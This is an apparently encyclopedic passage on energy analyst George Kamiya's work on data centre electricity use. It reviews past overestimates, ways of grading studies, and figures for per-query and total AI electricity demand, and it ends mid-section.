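# George Kamiya on AI's electricity demand and the generative AI boom

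## Who George Kamiya is, and the earlier forecasts behind the warnings about hype

George Kamiya is an energy analyst who studies the electricity use of digital technology, especially that of data centres, the buildings full of servers on which artificial intelligence (AI) runs. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, banks, consultancies, governments and academics have published widely different forecasts of AI's electricity demand. Kamiya accepts that AI is increasing electricity use, but he thinks that many of the forecasts rest on weak methods and that the press tends to report the most extreme ones.

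Kamiya wrote the fullest statement of this view, *Data Centre Energy Use* (Kamiya and Coroamă, 2025), with Vlad Coroamă of the Roegen Centre for Sustainability in Switzerland. A note on the title page gives them equal credit. They reviewed more than 100 publications and found projections of the energy use of the world's data centres in 2030 ranging from just over 200 to nearly 8,000 terawatt-hours. EDNA, a platform on connected devices within the intergovernmental 4E programme on energy efficiency, commissioned the work, but the conclusions are the authors' own.

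Kamiya began working on the subject at the International Energy Agency (IEA), the Paris body that advises governments on energy. He spent eight years there and led its analysis of digital technology, according to the OECD's *George Kamiya*, a conference biography. In 2023 he joined the GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, where he is now Director of Climate Insights. Reuben College's *George Kamiya*, a biography on the Oxford college's website, also lists reports he co-wrote as an independent consultant for the European Commission, the IEA and the UN's trade and development body.

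Kamiya is listed as "independent" on the 2025 review and among the peer reviewers of Spencer and Singh's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the IEA's 2026 report, whose drafts he and Coroamă both commented on. The word describes his consultancy, not his main job, which is with a telecoms industry body. That body does not represent the companies building most of the AI data centres. In *Mobile Net Zero 2026*, Kamiya (2026) puts telecoms operators' share of data centre energy use below 10%.

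### The terms

Analysts measure the yearly electricity use of a country or an industry in terawatt-hours (TWh). A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, or a trillion watt-hours (Wh). A single question to a chatbot uses so little electricity that analysts measure it in watt-hours. The figures for data centres include servers, storage, network equipment and cooling, but not cryptocurrency mining. In data centres, AI uses electricity for training, which builds a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Both depend on AI accelerators, which are chips built for this sort of computation, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). Capital expenditure is what companies spend on these chips and on other long-lived assets, such as buildings.

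Most governments do not collect statistics on data centres, so analysts have to estimate how much electricity they use. Some use bottom-up models, which multiply the number of installed devices by the power each one draws. Others add up the electricity use that companies or countries report. A third method, which Kamiya and Coroamă named temporal proxy extrapolation, takes a stand-in such as internet traffic, assumes rates of growth and efficiency improvement, and projects electricity use from those. They generally rate studies of this kind as low in quality, particularly when they project more than two or three years ahead. The ratings are subjective. Each of them scored every study separately on a six-point scale, and the two then discussed their differences. Every estimate also has a system boundary, the decision about which equipment and activities to count, and much of what follows depends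 on it.

### Half the grid for the internet, 1999

The oldest of the false alarms was a *Forbes* article by Peter Huber and Mark Mills, published on 31 May 1999 and headlined "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999) includes the article's text and the dispute it started.

Huber and Mills assumed that a typical PC and its peripherals needed 1,000 watts. With the average user online for 12 hours a week, they estimated that this equipment used about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Those figures give only 624 kilowatt-hours, but they assumed that business use was higher. After adding routers, servers and other supporting hardware, they estimated that the internet used 290 TWh, or 8% of US electricity demand. Computers off the network, and the electricity used to build them, brought the total to 13%. They then called it reasonable to project that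 "half of the electric grid" would power the digital economy within a decade.

The 1,000-watt figure was wrong. Within a month, four specialists, two of them from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, wrote to *Forbes* that a PC and monitor drew about 150 watts, and that an office machine with its printer averaged 60 watts over the year, allowing for sleep modes and time switched off. In *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, Koomey (2000) estimated that all the office, telecoms and network equipment in the US, including its manufacture, used about 3% of the country's electricity, compared with the 13% that Mills was still defending before Congress. Mills was also science adviser to the group that had published the underlying report, the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal industry association.

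Kamiya and Coroamă compare the forecast with what US data centres used in 2008, almost 2% of national electricity. This makes the forecast look slightly worse than it was, because it also covered home PCs, chip factories and phone networks. Amory Lovins, an energy analyst who disputed the article, had warned in June 1999 that with a broad enough definition one could count most of the commercial sector as digital. Koomey's 3% is the fairer comparison because its boundary is close to the one Mills used. Even so, that share would have had to grow about seventeenfold in ten years to reach half of US electricity use.

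Even so, US data centre demand more than doubled between 2000 and 2008. The corrections also had problems. In 2004 Koomey and colleagues, writing to counter the *Forbes* numbers, estimated that moving a gigabyte across the internet took 136 kilowatt-hours of electricity. A 2011 estimate by other researchers was 0.0064, about 20,000 times lower. Kamiya and Coroamă attribute about one order of magnitude of that gap to better equipment and the other three to differences in method, which made the 2004 figure too high and the 2011 figure too low.

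### Nearly 8,000 terawatt-hours by 2030

Andrae and Edler (2015), two researchers at Huawei in Sweden, made the highest forecast in the forty-to-one spread. Their paper, *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, projected global data centre electricity use to 2030 in best, expected and worst cases. The expected case was 2,967 TWh and the worst nearly 8,000 TWh.

The percentages attached to these numbers also vary. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030* gives the expected case as 7.5% of the world's electricity, while Kamiya and Coroamă give it as over 10%. Both use the same number of terawatt-hours, so the first share implies a world total of about 39,600 TWh in 2030, and the second a total below 30,000 TWh. Elsewhere, Kamiya and Coroamă use a projection of world demand in which 600 to 800 TWh is 1.8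 to 2.4% of the 2030 total. That implies a total of about 33,000 TWh, which matches neither of the others and would make the expected case about 9%.

The method multiplied data centre traffic by the electricity used per unit of traffic. Traffic was projected to grow by about 25% a year, or 28-fold over fifteen years, so the result depends on how fast efficiency improves. If the electricity per unit of traffic falls by 20% a year, consumption stays flat (1.25 × 0.80 = 1). If it falls by 10% a year, consumption rises nearly sixfold, and at 5% it rises thirteenfold. A moderate error in one annual rate can therefore produce a very large error in the forecast for 2030.

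A worse problem is that traffic was the wrong thing to multiply. A data centre's electricity use follows the computation its servers perform and, less closely, the data it stores. Kamiya and Coroamă hold that computation has no relation to traffic, and that storage has only a vague one. Sending a film to a million homes creates a lot of traffic but takes very little computing, whereas training an AI model may keep chips running at full capacity for weeks while sending little data out of the data centre. Kamiya reports that generative AI makes up only about 0.2% of mobile traffic, even as it drives up demand from data centres. Estimates based on traffic were far too high in the streaming years, but the same method could easily produce estimates that are too low for AI today.

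The forecasts were already inaccurate in the early years. Andrae and Edler's expected case started from 397 TWh in 2015, but a study that Kamiya and Coroamă rate highly found 220 TWh for that year. Andrae and Edler's best case for 2020 was 345 TWh, but the IEA later estimated 200 to 250 TWh.

Andrae later lowered his forecast. In a 2020 paper, the expected figure for 2030 was 974 TWh, a third of the original. Of two papers from 2019, one gave 974 TWh and the other 1,929 TWh. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, looked for the source of the much-quoted claims and found that Andrae also thought they were too high. By then the original figures had spread widely. A 2018 news feature in *Nature* had repeated them, and by February 2025 the 2015 paper had nearly 1,500 citations.

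### Thirty minutes of Netflix

The Shift Project, a French think tank, was one of the groups that used the 2015 model, applying it in 2019 to estimate the climate impact of online video. Newspapers on both sides of the Atlantic soon reported that watching half an hour of Netflix emitted 1.6 kg of carbon dioxide, as much as driving almost four miles.

Kamiya, then at the IEA, rebutted the claim. *Factcheck: What is the carbon footprint of streaming video on Netflix?* appeared on the climate website Carbon Brief in February 2020, and the IEA published its own version, *The carbon footprint of streaming video* (2020). The Shift Project's most striking mistake was to confuse megabits with megabytes. It had assumed a stream of 3 megabits per second, which transfers 1.35 gigabytes in an hour, but because a byte is eight bits, the error raised that figure to 10.8 gigabytes.

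Correcting this lowers the electricity for an hour of video from 6.1 kilowatt-hours to 0.78. Kamiya's own figure was 0.077, about a tenth of that. He calculated that the Shift Project had overstated the energy intensity of data centres about 35-fold and of networks about 50-fold. It had also understated the electricity used by viewers' devices fourfold, because it assumed that everyone watched on phones and laptops, when 70% of Netflix viewing was on televisions. Overall, it overstated electricity use about 80-fold and carbon emissions about 90-fold, which the 2025 review rounds to "two orders of magnitude", or roughly a hundredfold.

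The Shift Project replied in June 2020 with *Did The Shift Project really overestimate the carbon footprint of online video?*, in which Efoui Hess and Geist (2020) admitted the slip but said the 1.6 kg figure was in none of their reports. They wrote that a colleague had worked it out on the spot for a journalist from the news agency AFP, using a spreadsheet not designed for the question. Five years later, Kamiya and Coroamă nonetheless attributed the equivalent hourly figure to the 2019 study itself.

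Efoui Hess and Geist also argued that the unit error explained 90% of the gap between their number and Kamiya's. That is true in kilograms, since correcting the error cut their figure from 1.6 kg to 0.2 kg, but it is misleading if the figures are compared as ratios. Relative to Kamiya's final figure, the unit error inflated theirs by a factor of eight and everything else inflated it by a factor of about eleven, so the disputed assumptions mattered slightly more than the unit error. I think the evidence favours Kamiya on this, though his own numbers also changed.

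In the February version of the fact-check, Kamiya estimated 82 grams of carbon dioxide per hour and concluded that the claim he was checking overstated emissions by 30 to 60 times. In November he cut his estimate to 36 grams, partly because he had made a milder form of the traffic mistake by calculating network electricity per gigabyte. Newer research showed that this does not work for high-bitrate uses such as video, where electricity per hour of viewing is the better measure.

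One of its comparisons is also unfair. Kamiya applied the Shift Project's corrected figure to Netflix's 167 million subscribers, assuming each streamed two hours a day. He got 94 TWh a year and remarked that this was 200 times what Netflix reported using. But Netflix's 0.45 TWh leaves out the televisions and the networks. The same calculation with his own figure of 0.077 kilowatt-hours per hour of streaming gives about 9 TWh, twenty times Netflix's number. That factor of twenty comes from leaving out televisions and networks, and the remaining factor of ten from the Shift Project's assumptions.

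### The lesson, and how far it reaches

Kamiya and Coroamă conclude from this history that the lower, more conservative estimates proved closer to the truth, and that alarming numbers are very hard to dislodge once the public has absorbed them. On the second point, they cite Brandolini's law, the adage that refuting nonsense takes far more effort than producing it. The record supports this, since Koomey was already complaining in 2000 that the press still cited Mills's figures after they had been refuted, and Andrae could not withdraw his own from circulation.

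The first point is a weaker guide to the future. The Shift Project built on Andrae and Edler's model, so the three alarming forecasts count as only two independent failures, and they were chosen because they had failed. The low estimates of the 2010s also came true because more efficient servers and a move from small server rooms to very large data centres offset nearly all the growth in demand. Kamiya warned in the 2020 fact-check that this might not last, and named machine learning among the technologies that could end it.

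By 2025, Kamiya and Coroamă thought that efficiency no longer offset demand. Under the heading "Déjà vu or is it for real?", they write that data centre consumption is clearly rising, largely because of generative AI. Measured growth since 2018 supports this. They do not treat the old overestimates as proof that the present forecasts are wrong.

Trusting the lowest number would also have worked poorly in recent years. In 2020 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, published a projection that the world's data centres would use 411 TWh in 2030. Kamiya's 2026 report for the GSMA cites a projection of around 950 TWh for the same year, which is more than twice as high and very close to the 974 TWh that Andrae reached by revising downwards.

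## How much electricity data centres use, and why Kamiya accepts that the growth is real

Kamiya and Coroamă estimate that the world's data centres used 300 to 380 TWh of electricity in 2023. No one meters the total, so they graded the published estimates, set the weak ones aside, and checked the rest against national figures and company reports. They also found that consumption had grown quickly since about 2018, after hardly growing for years.

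### Grading more than 100 studies

They judged each publication by its method, the quality and age of its data, and how well its authors had filled the gaps. They had planned a fixed scoring scheme but dropped it because the studies differed too much. One study covered nearly every data centre in Germany, about 5% of the world's, while another covered about half of the world's data centres with less precision. Both scaled their samples up to the world. The larger sample is probably the better guide, but there is no formula for how much better. They gave no global study the top grade, because complete official data do not exist. They did not grade any study that failed to explain its method.

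The seven studies they rated "low" all used temporal proxy extrapolation and gave figures for 2023 ranging from 480 to 2,000 TWh. The 22 studies with better grades gave figures from 190 to 560 TWh.

Kamiya and Coroamă conclude that a study's method is a good predictor of its quality. This is partly circular, because method was one of the things they graded. Method also doesn't fully explain the errors. Andrae's 2019 and 2020 papers still extrapolated from traffic, but they used more realistic assumptions and received a "low-medium" grade. Studies with that grade averaged 387 TWh for 2023, not far from the 335 TWh average of the best studies. Outdated data and bad starting figures seem to have caused much of the error.

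An author's employer was a poor guide to a study's quality. The worst studies published before 2024 came from Huawei, McMaster University in Canada and the Shift Project, while the best came from an equally mixed group, including a US government laboratory, the IEA and the telecoms companies Ericsson and Telia. Peer review was no better a guide, as five of the nine global estimates published in peer-reviewed journals since 2014 were rated "low" or "low-medium".

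Banks and consultancies are a partial exception, since most of their recent reports either extrapolated or did not explain their methods. Boston Consulting Group published an estimate of 126 TWh for US data centre use in 2022, and nine months later published one of 325 TWh for 2024. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's figure for 2023 was 178 TWh.

Kamiya also had to grade his own work. He and Coroamă gave a "high" grade to a report Kamiya had written for the European Commission and to IEA estimates from his years at the agency. The grades may well be fair, but only Coroamă was independent of that work.

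### Advice for journalists and officials

Since neither an employer's name nor peer review is a safe guide, Kamiya and Coroamă suggest four questions for non-experts:

- Does the study rely mainly on measured data or a bottom-up model?
- Does it make clear what it includes and excludes?
- Do its authors have demonstrated expertise in modelling data centre energy?
- If it looks more than five years ahead, does it have several scenarios, and does it model the causes of demand instead of applying a compound growth rate?

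If the answer to more than two of these is "no" or "I don't know", the study is likely to be weak. The test is lenient. Andrae and Edler's 2015 paper, the source of the nearly 8,000 TWh forecast, fails on method and growth assumptions, but it offered three scenarios and made its scope reasonably clear. A reader would reject it only if they also doubted the authors' expertise.

They also ask journalists not to exaggerate or play down the problem by picking out the most extreme scenario. Low projections can mislead as badly as high ones. The lowest they found for 2030, just over 200 TWh, is about half of what data centres used in 2024. They advise officials to publish national statistics, make operators disclose their electricity use, and avoid relying on sources with conflicts of interest.

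Kamiya has himself departed from the 2025 review's advice to avoid projecting more than five years ahead. *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways*, a June 2026 paper by Fan, Wilson, Kamiya and a fourth author, extrapolates demand to 2050 and arrives at 1,800 to 5,000 TWh. It uses an e-government index as a proxy for digital growth. The four researchers argue that climate planning needs a long horizon, and they based their lower bound on years when efficiency kept consumption flat, to limit the usual exaggeration. They also warn that anyone forecasting during a rapid expansion risks falling into a "hype cycle" trap.

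### Three routes to the 2023 figure

Other reviewers have handled the same literature differently. In *Sources of data center energy estimates*, a 2022 review of 46 publications, Mytton and Ashtine declined to rank individual studies and looked at where their data came from. They could not trace about a fifth of the sources, because the web link was dead or the citation too vague. In *Data center energy and AI in 2025*, Mytton is stricter than Kamiya and Coroamă and trusts only two research groups, one around Eric Masanet of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and the other at Germany's Borderstep Institute. Relying on these two groups still does not settle the number, because Borderstep's estimate for 2018, 310 to 330 TWh, is more than 50% higher than the 205 TWh estimated by Masanet's group.

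Kamiya and Coroamă estimated data centres' electricity use in three ways. The global studies they rated "high" gave 210 to 440 TWh for 2023, with an average base case of 335 TWh. Adding up the best regional and national figures gave 290 to 470 TWh, with a central estimate of 360 TWh. North America accounted for 125 to 200 TWh of this total, Asia-Pacific for 105 to 180, Europe for 55 to 80, and the rest of the world for 5 to 10. The summed range is probably too wide, because the total would reach either end only if every region were at its minimum or every region were at its maximum.

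Their final estimate of 300 to 380 TWh came from company data. They gathered figures for 60 large operators, whose data centres used about 200 TWh. They assumed these companies make up 70 to 90% of the market for hyperscale data centres (the very large sites that cloud companies run) and colocation centres (which rent space to others). That puts the whole market at 220 to 285 TWh. They added 71 TWh for the data centres that ordinary businesses run for themselves, and 10 to 20 TWh for the rest.

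The 71 TWh is the weakest part of the estimate, because it dates from 2018 and they assumed it had not changed. It implies that data centres outside the hyperscale and colocation market use about a quarter of the electricity, although the market research they cite gives those data centres about 38% of capacity. If their share of electricity were also 38%, the world total would be 355 to 460 TWh. Capacity is only a rough guide to consumption, so the real correction may be smaller, but it would still raise the total.

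The regional total puts data centres at around 3.5% of US electricity, but the Berkeley laboratory's study, which Kamiya and Coroamă call highly credible, found 4.4%. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, and that their use had grown by 12% a year for five years. At that rate, they would have used about 370 TWh in 2023. The estimate of 300 to 380 TWh is therefore plausible, but the true figure is probably in the upper half of that range.

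### Flat until 2018, then fast

Global consumption rose from 194 TWh in 2010 to 205 TWh in 2018, or about 0.7% a year. Kamiya and Coroamă estimate that it has grown by 8 to 13% a year since then. That estimate depends heavily on the 2018 starting point, because they compared their own range for 2023 with the 205 TWh from Masanet's group. Using Borderstep's figure for 2018 instead would show little or no growth.

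The company data fit the lower starting point better. Data centre electricity use at the 60 operators doubled between 2018 and 2023. Halving the 220 to 285 TWh for their market and adding the same allowances for everything else gives roughly 190 to 235 TWh for 2018. Masanet's figure is within that range, while Borderstep's is well above it.

Growth was fastest at the largest companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together used around 35 TWh in 2018 and over 110 TWh in 2023, including offices and Amazon's warehouses. Few operators report how much of their total goes to data centres, so Kamiya and Coroamă estimated it at about 90 TWh for the four companies in 2023, more than triple the 2018 level. On these figures, the four accounted for at least 60 TWh of the roughly 100 TWh that the 60 operators added.

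Data centres kept becoming more efficient between 2015 and 2022, but demand grew faster. *Energy Consumption in Data Centres and Broadband Communication Networks in the EU* (Kamiya and Bertoldi, 2024) reports that the number of workloads in the world's data centres rose from 180 million to 800 million over those years, or about 24% a year. The electricity used per workload fell by 13 to 17% a year, but it would have had to fall by 19% a year to keep total consumption flat.

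Fan and colleagues think efficiency gains have probably slowed. Some of the savings that kept consumption flat before 2018 are hard to repeat. A business can close its server room and move to the cloud only once, and a site that already uses little electricity for cooling can't save much more. Meanwhile, demand has accelerated. At Meta, the computing needed for machine learning more than doubled each year, while data centre electricity use grew by about 40% a year. Kamiya and Bertoldi already expected AI computing to outgrow the efficiency gains.

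Kamiya and Coroamă say that generative AI is largely responsible for the current rise, but most of the growth from 2018 to 2023 must have come from other computing. By their own estimates, AI used 30 to 50 TWh in 2023, while total consumption had risen by about 95 to 175 TWh since 2018. ChatGPT also appeared only at the end of 2022.

The claim fits 2025 better. The IEA found that data centre consumption grew by 17% in 2025, to 485 TWh, and that consumption at AI-focused centres grew by 50%. The overall rate exceeds the 8 to 13% that Kamiya and Coroamă had calculated for earlier years, and is closer to the 20% they had treated as a high case. Data centres added about 70 TWh in 2025, six times the increase over the eight years to 2018. The IEA's finding is not a fully independent check, since both men commented on drafts of its report, and the agency also relies on modelling. But if the IEA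 is even roughly right, their trend was too low for 2025.

### Ireland, Virginia and the world

Kamiya and Bertoldi estimated that data centres in the European Union used 45 to 65 TWh in 2022, or 1.8 to 2.6% of its electricity. They used national estimates for eight countries, which had 77% of the EU's data centre capacity. For five more, they combined installed capacity with assumptions about how heavily operators used it and how much extra power went to cooling and other overheads. The other fourteen had only 4% of the capacity, and for most of these they assumed that data centres used 2% of the service sector's electricity. Only the Irish and Dutch figures came mainly from metered data.

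Data centres' share of electricity use varied widely around the average, from as little as 0.4% in some member states to 18% in Ireland, where their use had risen from 1.2 TWh in 2015 to 5.3 TWh in 2022. By 2023 the Irish share was 21%, and Virginia's was also above a fifth. In China it was around 1%.

Kamiya and Coroamă expect electric vehicles, air conditioners and electricity-intensive manufacturing to add more demand worldwide than data centres. The 70 TWh that data centres added in 2025 equals only about a quarter of 1% of the world's electricity use. In Singapore, however, the sector that includes data centres and telecoms networks has accounted for nearly half of the growth in national electricity use since 2020.

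Even a modest national increase can overload a local grid, because companies cluster data centres in a few places and, as Fan and colleagues point out, data centres and energy infrastructure are built on different timetables. Mytton and Ashtine give the example of west London, where companies had requested as much power for data centres as tens of thousands of homes use, and housing projects faced delays into the late 2020s.

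## Why figures for a single query and for AI's share are uncertain

Kamiya does not appear to have published his own figure for how much electricity a single AI query uses. In July 2024, he and Lynn Kaack of the Hertie School lectured on AI's greenhouse gas emissions at Climate Change AI's online summer school (Climate Change AI, 2024). An attendee's notes, *My notes from Climate Change AI summer school 2024* (amirpasha, 2024), include what they said about inference's share of AI's electricity use and machine learning's share of Google's electricity use, but no figure for a single query.

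Anyone who estimates the electricity behind an AI query has to choose between a top-down and a bottom-up method. The closest parallel in the review by Kamiya and Coroamă is two internet estimates that differed by a factor of 20,000, mostly because they used different methods and system boundaries. For the internet, a top-down estimate divides a whole system's electricity use by its traffic and can easily include equipment that has little to do with that traffic, while a bottom-up estimate adds up the devices along a route and can easily miss some.

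### From 3 watt-hours to 0.24

In 2023 the usual figure for a ChatGPT query was 3 Wh, supposedly ten times as much as a Google search. The researcher Alex de Vries derived it from an estimate of ChatGPT's computing costs by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. SemiAnalysis assumed that a typical user sent 4,000 tokens and got 2,000 back. A token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of a word on average, so the typical answer would have been about 1,500 words.

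The research group Epoch AI redid the calculation in early 2025 for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* gives each step:

- A model performs about two calculations per token for each of its active parameters, the learned numbers it uses to produce that token. With 100 billion active parameters and an answer of 500 tokens, that makes 100 trillion calculations.
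- Nvidia's H100 chip can perform 989 trillion calculations a second, so at full speed it would need a tenth of a second. Epoch AI assumed that chips answering queries reach only 10% of full speed, which makes it one second.
- Including its share of the server and the cooling, each chip can draw up to 1,500 watts. Epoch AI assumed 70% of that, or 1,050 watts.

One second at 1,050 watts is 0.29 Wh, which Epoch AI rounds to 0.3. The shorter answer accounts for about a factor of four of the tenfold drop from de Vries's figure, and newer chips, a smaller model and a lower assumed power draw account for most of the rest. Much of the drop is therefore a correction to the 2023 figure rather than a gain in efficiency.

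Only the chip's speed and power rating are public. OpenAI has not disclosed the number of parameters, and the 10% is a rough guess. With other reasonable assumptions, Epoch AI gets 0.1 to 4 Wh. The length of the user's input affects the result even more than these assumptions do. A query with a 10,000-token document takes about 2.5 Wh, and one with 100,000 tokens, or about 200 pages, takes almost 40 Wh.

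Even measured figures may not apply to commercial services. Researchers led by Sasha Luccioni measured about 4 Wh per query for BLOOM, an open model of comparable size, but on a lightly used research cluster that handled requests one at a time. Commercial services process many requests together, which uses far less electricity per request.

Companies then began to publish numbers. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh, without explaining how the company had arrived at this. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton asked which model and year the figure referred to, and whether it included training, cooling and networking. Google followed in August with 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to its Gemini chatbot. In *AI Energy*, Mytton described this as the first breakdown from a whole system serving real users.

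Google's number is the best of these, but it has limits too. Ritchie (2025) reports in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?* that Google estimated the median prompt had used 33 times as much energy a year earlier. That implies about 8 Wh in 2024, when GPT-4o needed 0.3 Wh on Epoch AI's assumptions. The two figures probably can't both describe a typical chatbot of that year.

A median also cannot be multiplied by the number of prompts to get total electricity use. If 99 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and one long task uses a hundred times as much, the median is still 0.24 Wh, but the average is about 0.48 Wh.

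Epoch AI now gives a higher figure than before. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh. The new figure includes a share of the energy spent on developing the model, which the old one did not, so the increase does not mean that chatbots have become less efficient.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh per query with Kamiya's March 2020 estimate that an hour of Netflix used 120 to 240 Wh, and concluded that a query uses as much electricity as five to ten seconds of video. Kamiya later lowered his estimate to 77 Wh, which would make it 16 seconds. The two figures also cover different equipment, since the streaming estimate includes the viewer's television, while the usual figures for a query leave out the user's phone or laptop.

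### Ten billion queries a day

Even a perfect figure for a text query would be of little use in estimating AI's total consumption. The IEA found in 2026 that the energy needed for a given AI task had been falling at least tenfold a year, but that video generation, reasoning and agentic tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more than simple text. In an agentic task, the model plans, uses other software and works through several steps without supervision. A chart by Spencer and Singh puts simple text at tenths of a watt-hour and agentic tasks at tens of watt-hours.

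Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, works through a sum from the same IEA report. Suppose that a text query takes 1 Wh, which is generous, and that people send 10 billion a day, roughly the number of Google searches and four times what ChatGPT reports:

1 Wh × 10 billion × 365 days = 3.65 TWh a year

AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025, so all these queries would account for about 2% of their electricity. At Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per query, the share would be about 0.6%.

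Conversely, dividing the 155 TWh among the same 10 billion daily queries gives 42 Wh each, about 140 times Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but the larger figure includes the electricity AI data centres use for everything other than chatbot queries. Much of the gap between the two internet estimates has the same cause.

It is less clear what uses the other 98%. Training each of the largest models has taken less than 1 TWh, as far as companies have reported. xAI's Grok 4 took 0.31 TWh. Experiments and abandoned models add to this. Ostrovsky reports that the final training run made up less than a quarter of research and development computing at the three AI companies Epoch AI examined. If the same was true of xAI, developing Grok 4 took at least 1.2 TWh. That minimum is under 1% of the 155 TWh.

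Agents probably cannot explain the gap for 2025 either. Ritchie allows 100 Wh for an agentic task, including cooling and other overheads. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 4 billion tasks a day, or 170 million people each running 24. Someone running 24 tasks a day would use 2.4 kWh, around 7% of the average American's daily electricity use. Someone asking a hundred simple questions a day would use about 0.03 kWh, so an average over both kinds of user would not represent either.

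Ritchie thinks the most likely explanation is AI that people use without asking for it, such as summaries in search results, social media feeds, advertising, content moderation and translation. Companies do not publish the breakdown needed to check this. The 155 TWh estimate does not depend on that breakdown, because the IEA modelled it from server shipments and the power servers draw.

### Training and inference

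Kamiya and Coroamă estimate that training accounts for 20 to 40% of the electricity used by machine learning, inference for 60 to 70%, and experiments during development for less than 10%. They include this breakdown to correct an early emphasis on training. The first studies of AI's footprint focused mainly on training a single language model.

The data behind the split come from papers that Meta and Google researchers published in 2022, so they describe the years before ChatGPT. At that time, machine learning made up 10 to 15% of Google's electricity use, or 2 to 3 TWh in 2021. Machine learning's electricity use was growing by 20 to 30% a year, no faster than the company's total.

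Kamiya and Coroamă expected inference's share to rise as more people used generative AI. They also expected phones and laptops to take over some of the work. That would lower the figures for data centres, but part of the reduction would just be electricity use moved to users' own devices.

Epoch AI's findings on research computing suggest that at least the figure for experiments is out of date for the leading developers. In the older data, experiments used less electricity than training. But the companies that Epoch AI examined, including OpenAI, spent more than three times as much on computing for other work, excluding inference, as on final training runs. These figures cannot replace the old split because they omit inference and measure spending rather than electricity use, but they make it risky to apply percentages from 2022 to a company developing frontier models now.

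### AI's share in 2023

Kamiya and Coroamă give two ranges for the electricity that AI used in 2023. The range is 10 to 50 TWh in their summary, or 5 to 15% of the total for all data centres, and 30 to 50 TWh in their discussion, or 10 to 15%. They do not explain the difference, but they seem to be reporting other studies' findings in the summary and their own view in the discussion. The discussion's range matches the estimate from SemiAnalysis, the study they praise most. The summary's 5% is also slightly off, as 10 TWh is only about 3% of their total for data centres.

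In the studies Kamiya and Coroamă collected, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley estimated about 12 and 13 TWh for 2023, while the market researcher IDC, the equipment maker Schneider Electric and the consultancy Deloitte estimated between 33 and 45 TWh. The research firm Gartner estimated 195 TWh, which would have been more than half of all data centre electricity. Kamiya and Coroamă could not assess that number because Gartner does not disclose its method. They nonetheless write in their conclusions that all sources agree on "just a few dozen TWh", which is not true of Gartner.

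Estimates of AI's electricity use differ partly because analysts differ in which hardware they count. Some count only Nvidia's GPUs. Others add accelerators from other makers, and some may include a share of the ordinary processors that also run AI models. Because of these differences, and because few of the studies explain their methods in enough detail, Kamiya and Coroamă did not grade the AI estimates as they had graded those for data centres as a whole.

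Even the higher of Kamiya and Coroamă's two ranges may be too low. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that AI servers in the United States alone used 40 TWh in 2023, ten times Goldman Sachs's figure for the country. Elsewhere in their review, Kamiya and Coroamă assume that the US has about half of the world's AI computing. Combining the two gives a world total of about 80 TWh, or more than a fifth of all data centre electricity.

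The IEA's later figures are less decisive. If AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025, 50% more than the year before, they used about 103 TWh in 2024. They could have used 50 TWh or less in 2023 only if their consumption at least doubled in 2024. That is possible, since Morgan Stanley thought it more than tripled that year, though from a much lower base.

### A misreading that made AI look smaller

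The IEA's report *Electricity 2024*, published in January 2024, had given a lower forecast of 90 TWh for AI's electricity use in 2026. Kamiya and Coroamă traced the number to the same 2023 article by de Vries and concluded that the IEA, where Kamiya had worked until the year before, had probably misread the article.

De Vries calculated from Nvidia's sales that the AI servers it supplied in 2023 could use 5.7 to 8.9 TWh a year, and that those supplied in 2027 could use 85 to 134 TWh. The IEA apparently treated these figures as the consumption of all AI servers in those years. But older servers keep running after new ones arrive, so each year's total has to include their consumption too.

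Kamiya and Coroamă did the addition, assuming that the yearly increase grew in a straight line between 2023 and 2027. De Vries gave no starting value, but their totals imply about 8 TWh for chips already running before 2023. The intermediate years follow from those assumptions:

| Year | Added by that year's chips (TWh) | Running total (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6–9 | 14–17 |
| 2024 | 26–40 | 39–57 |
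| 2025 | 46–71 | 85–129 |
| 2026 | 65–103 | 150–231 |
| 2027 | 85–134 | 236–365 |

The correction nearly triples the figure for 2027, so Kamiya's scrutiny can raise estimates as well as lower them. Experts can also make this kind of mistake. Kamiya and Coroamă found the same misreading in a 2024 *Nature* article whose authors included Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet, two of the field's most experienced researchers.

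The corrected totals are still rough. If the additions had grown by a constant percentage each year instead of in a straight line, the 2027 total would be about 176 to 271 TWh, a quarter lower. The sum also assumes that no chips retire. Kamiya and Coroamă note that de Vries overestimated electricity use by assuming that every chip always runs at full capacity, but underestimated it by leaving out all accelerators that Nvidia did not make.

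For 2025, the omissions seem to have mattered more. The IEA's estimate of 155 TWh for AI-focused data centres is above the top of the corrected range for that year, although it covers whole facilities and not just servers with Nvidia chips. It is also far above the 90 TWh the agency projected for 2026.

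## The projection for AI in 2030 and the spending argument behind it

Kamiya and Coroamă project that AI in data centres will use 200 to 400 TWh of electricity in 2030, up from 30 to 50 TWh in 2023. That would be 35 to 50% of what they expect all data centres to use. They call some analysts' figures of 700 to 900 TWh unrealistic, mainly because they worked out what the chips would cost and doubted that companies would spend that much by 2030.

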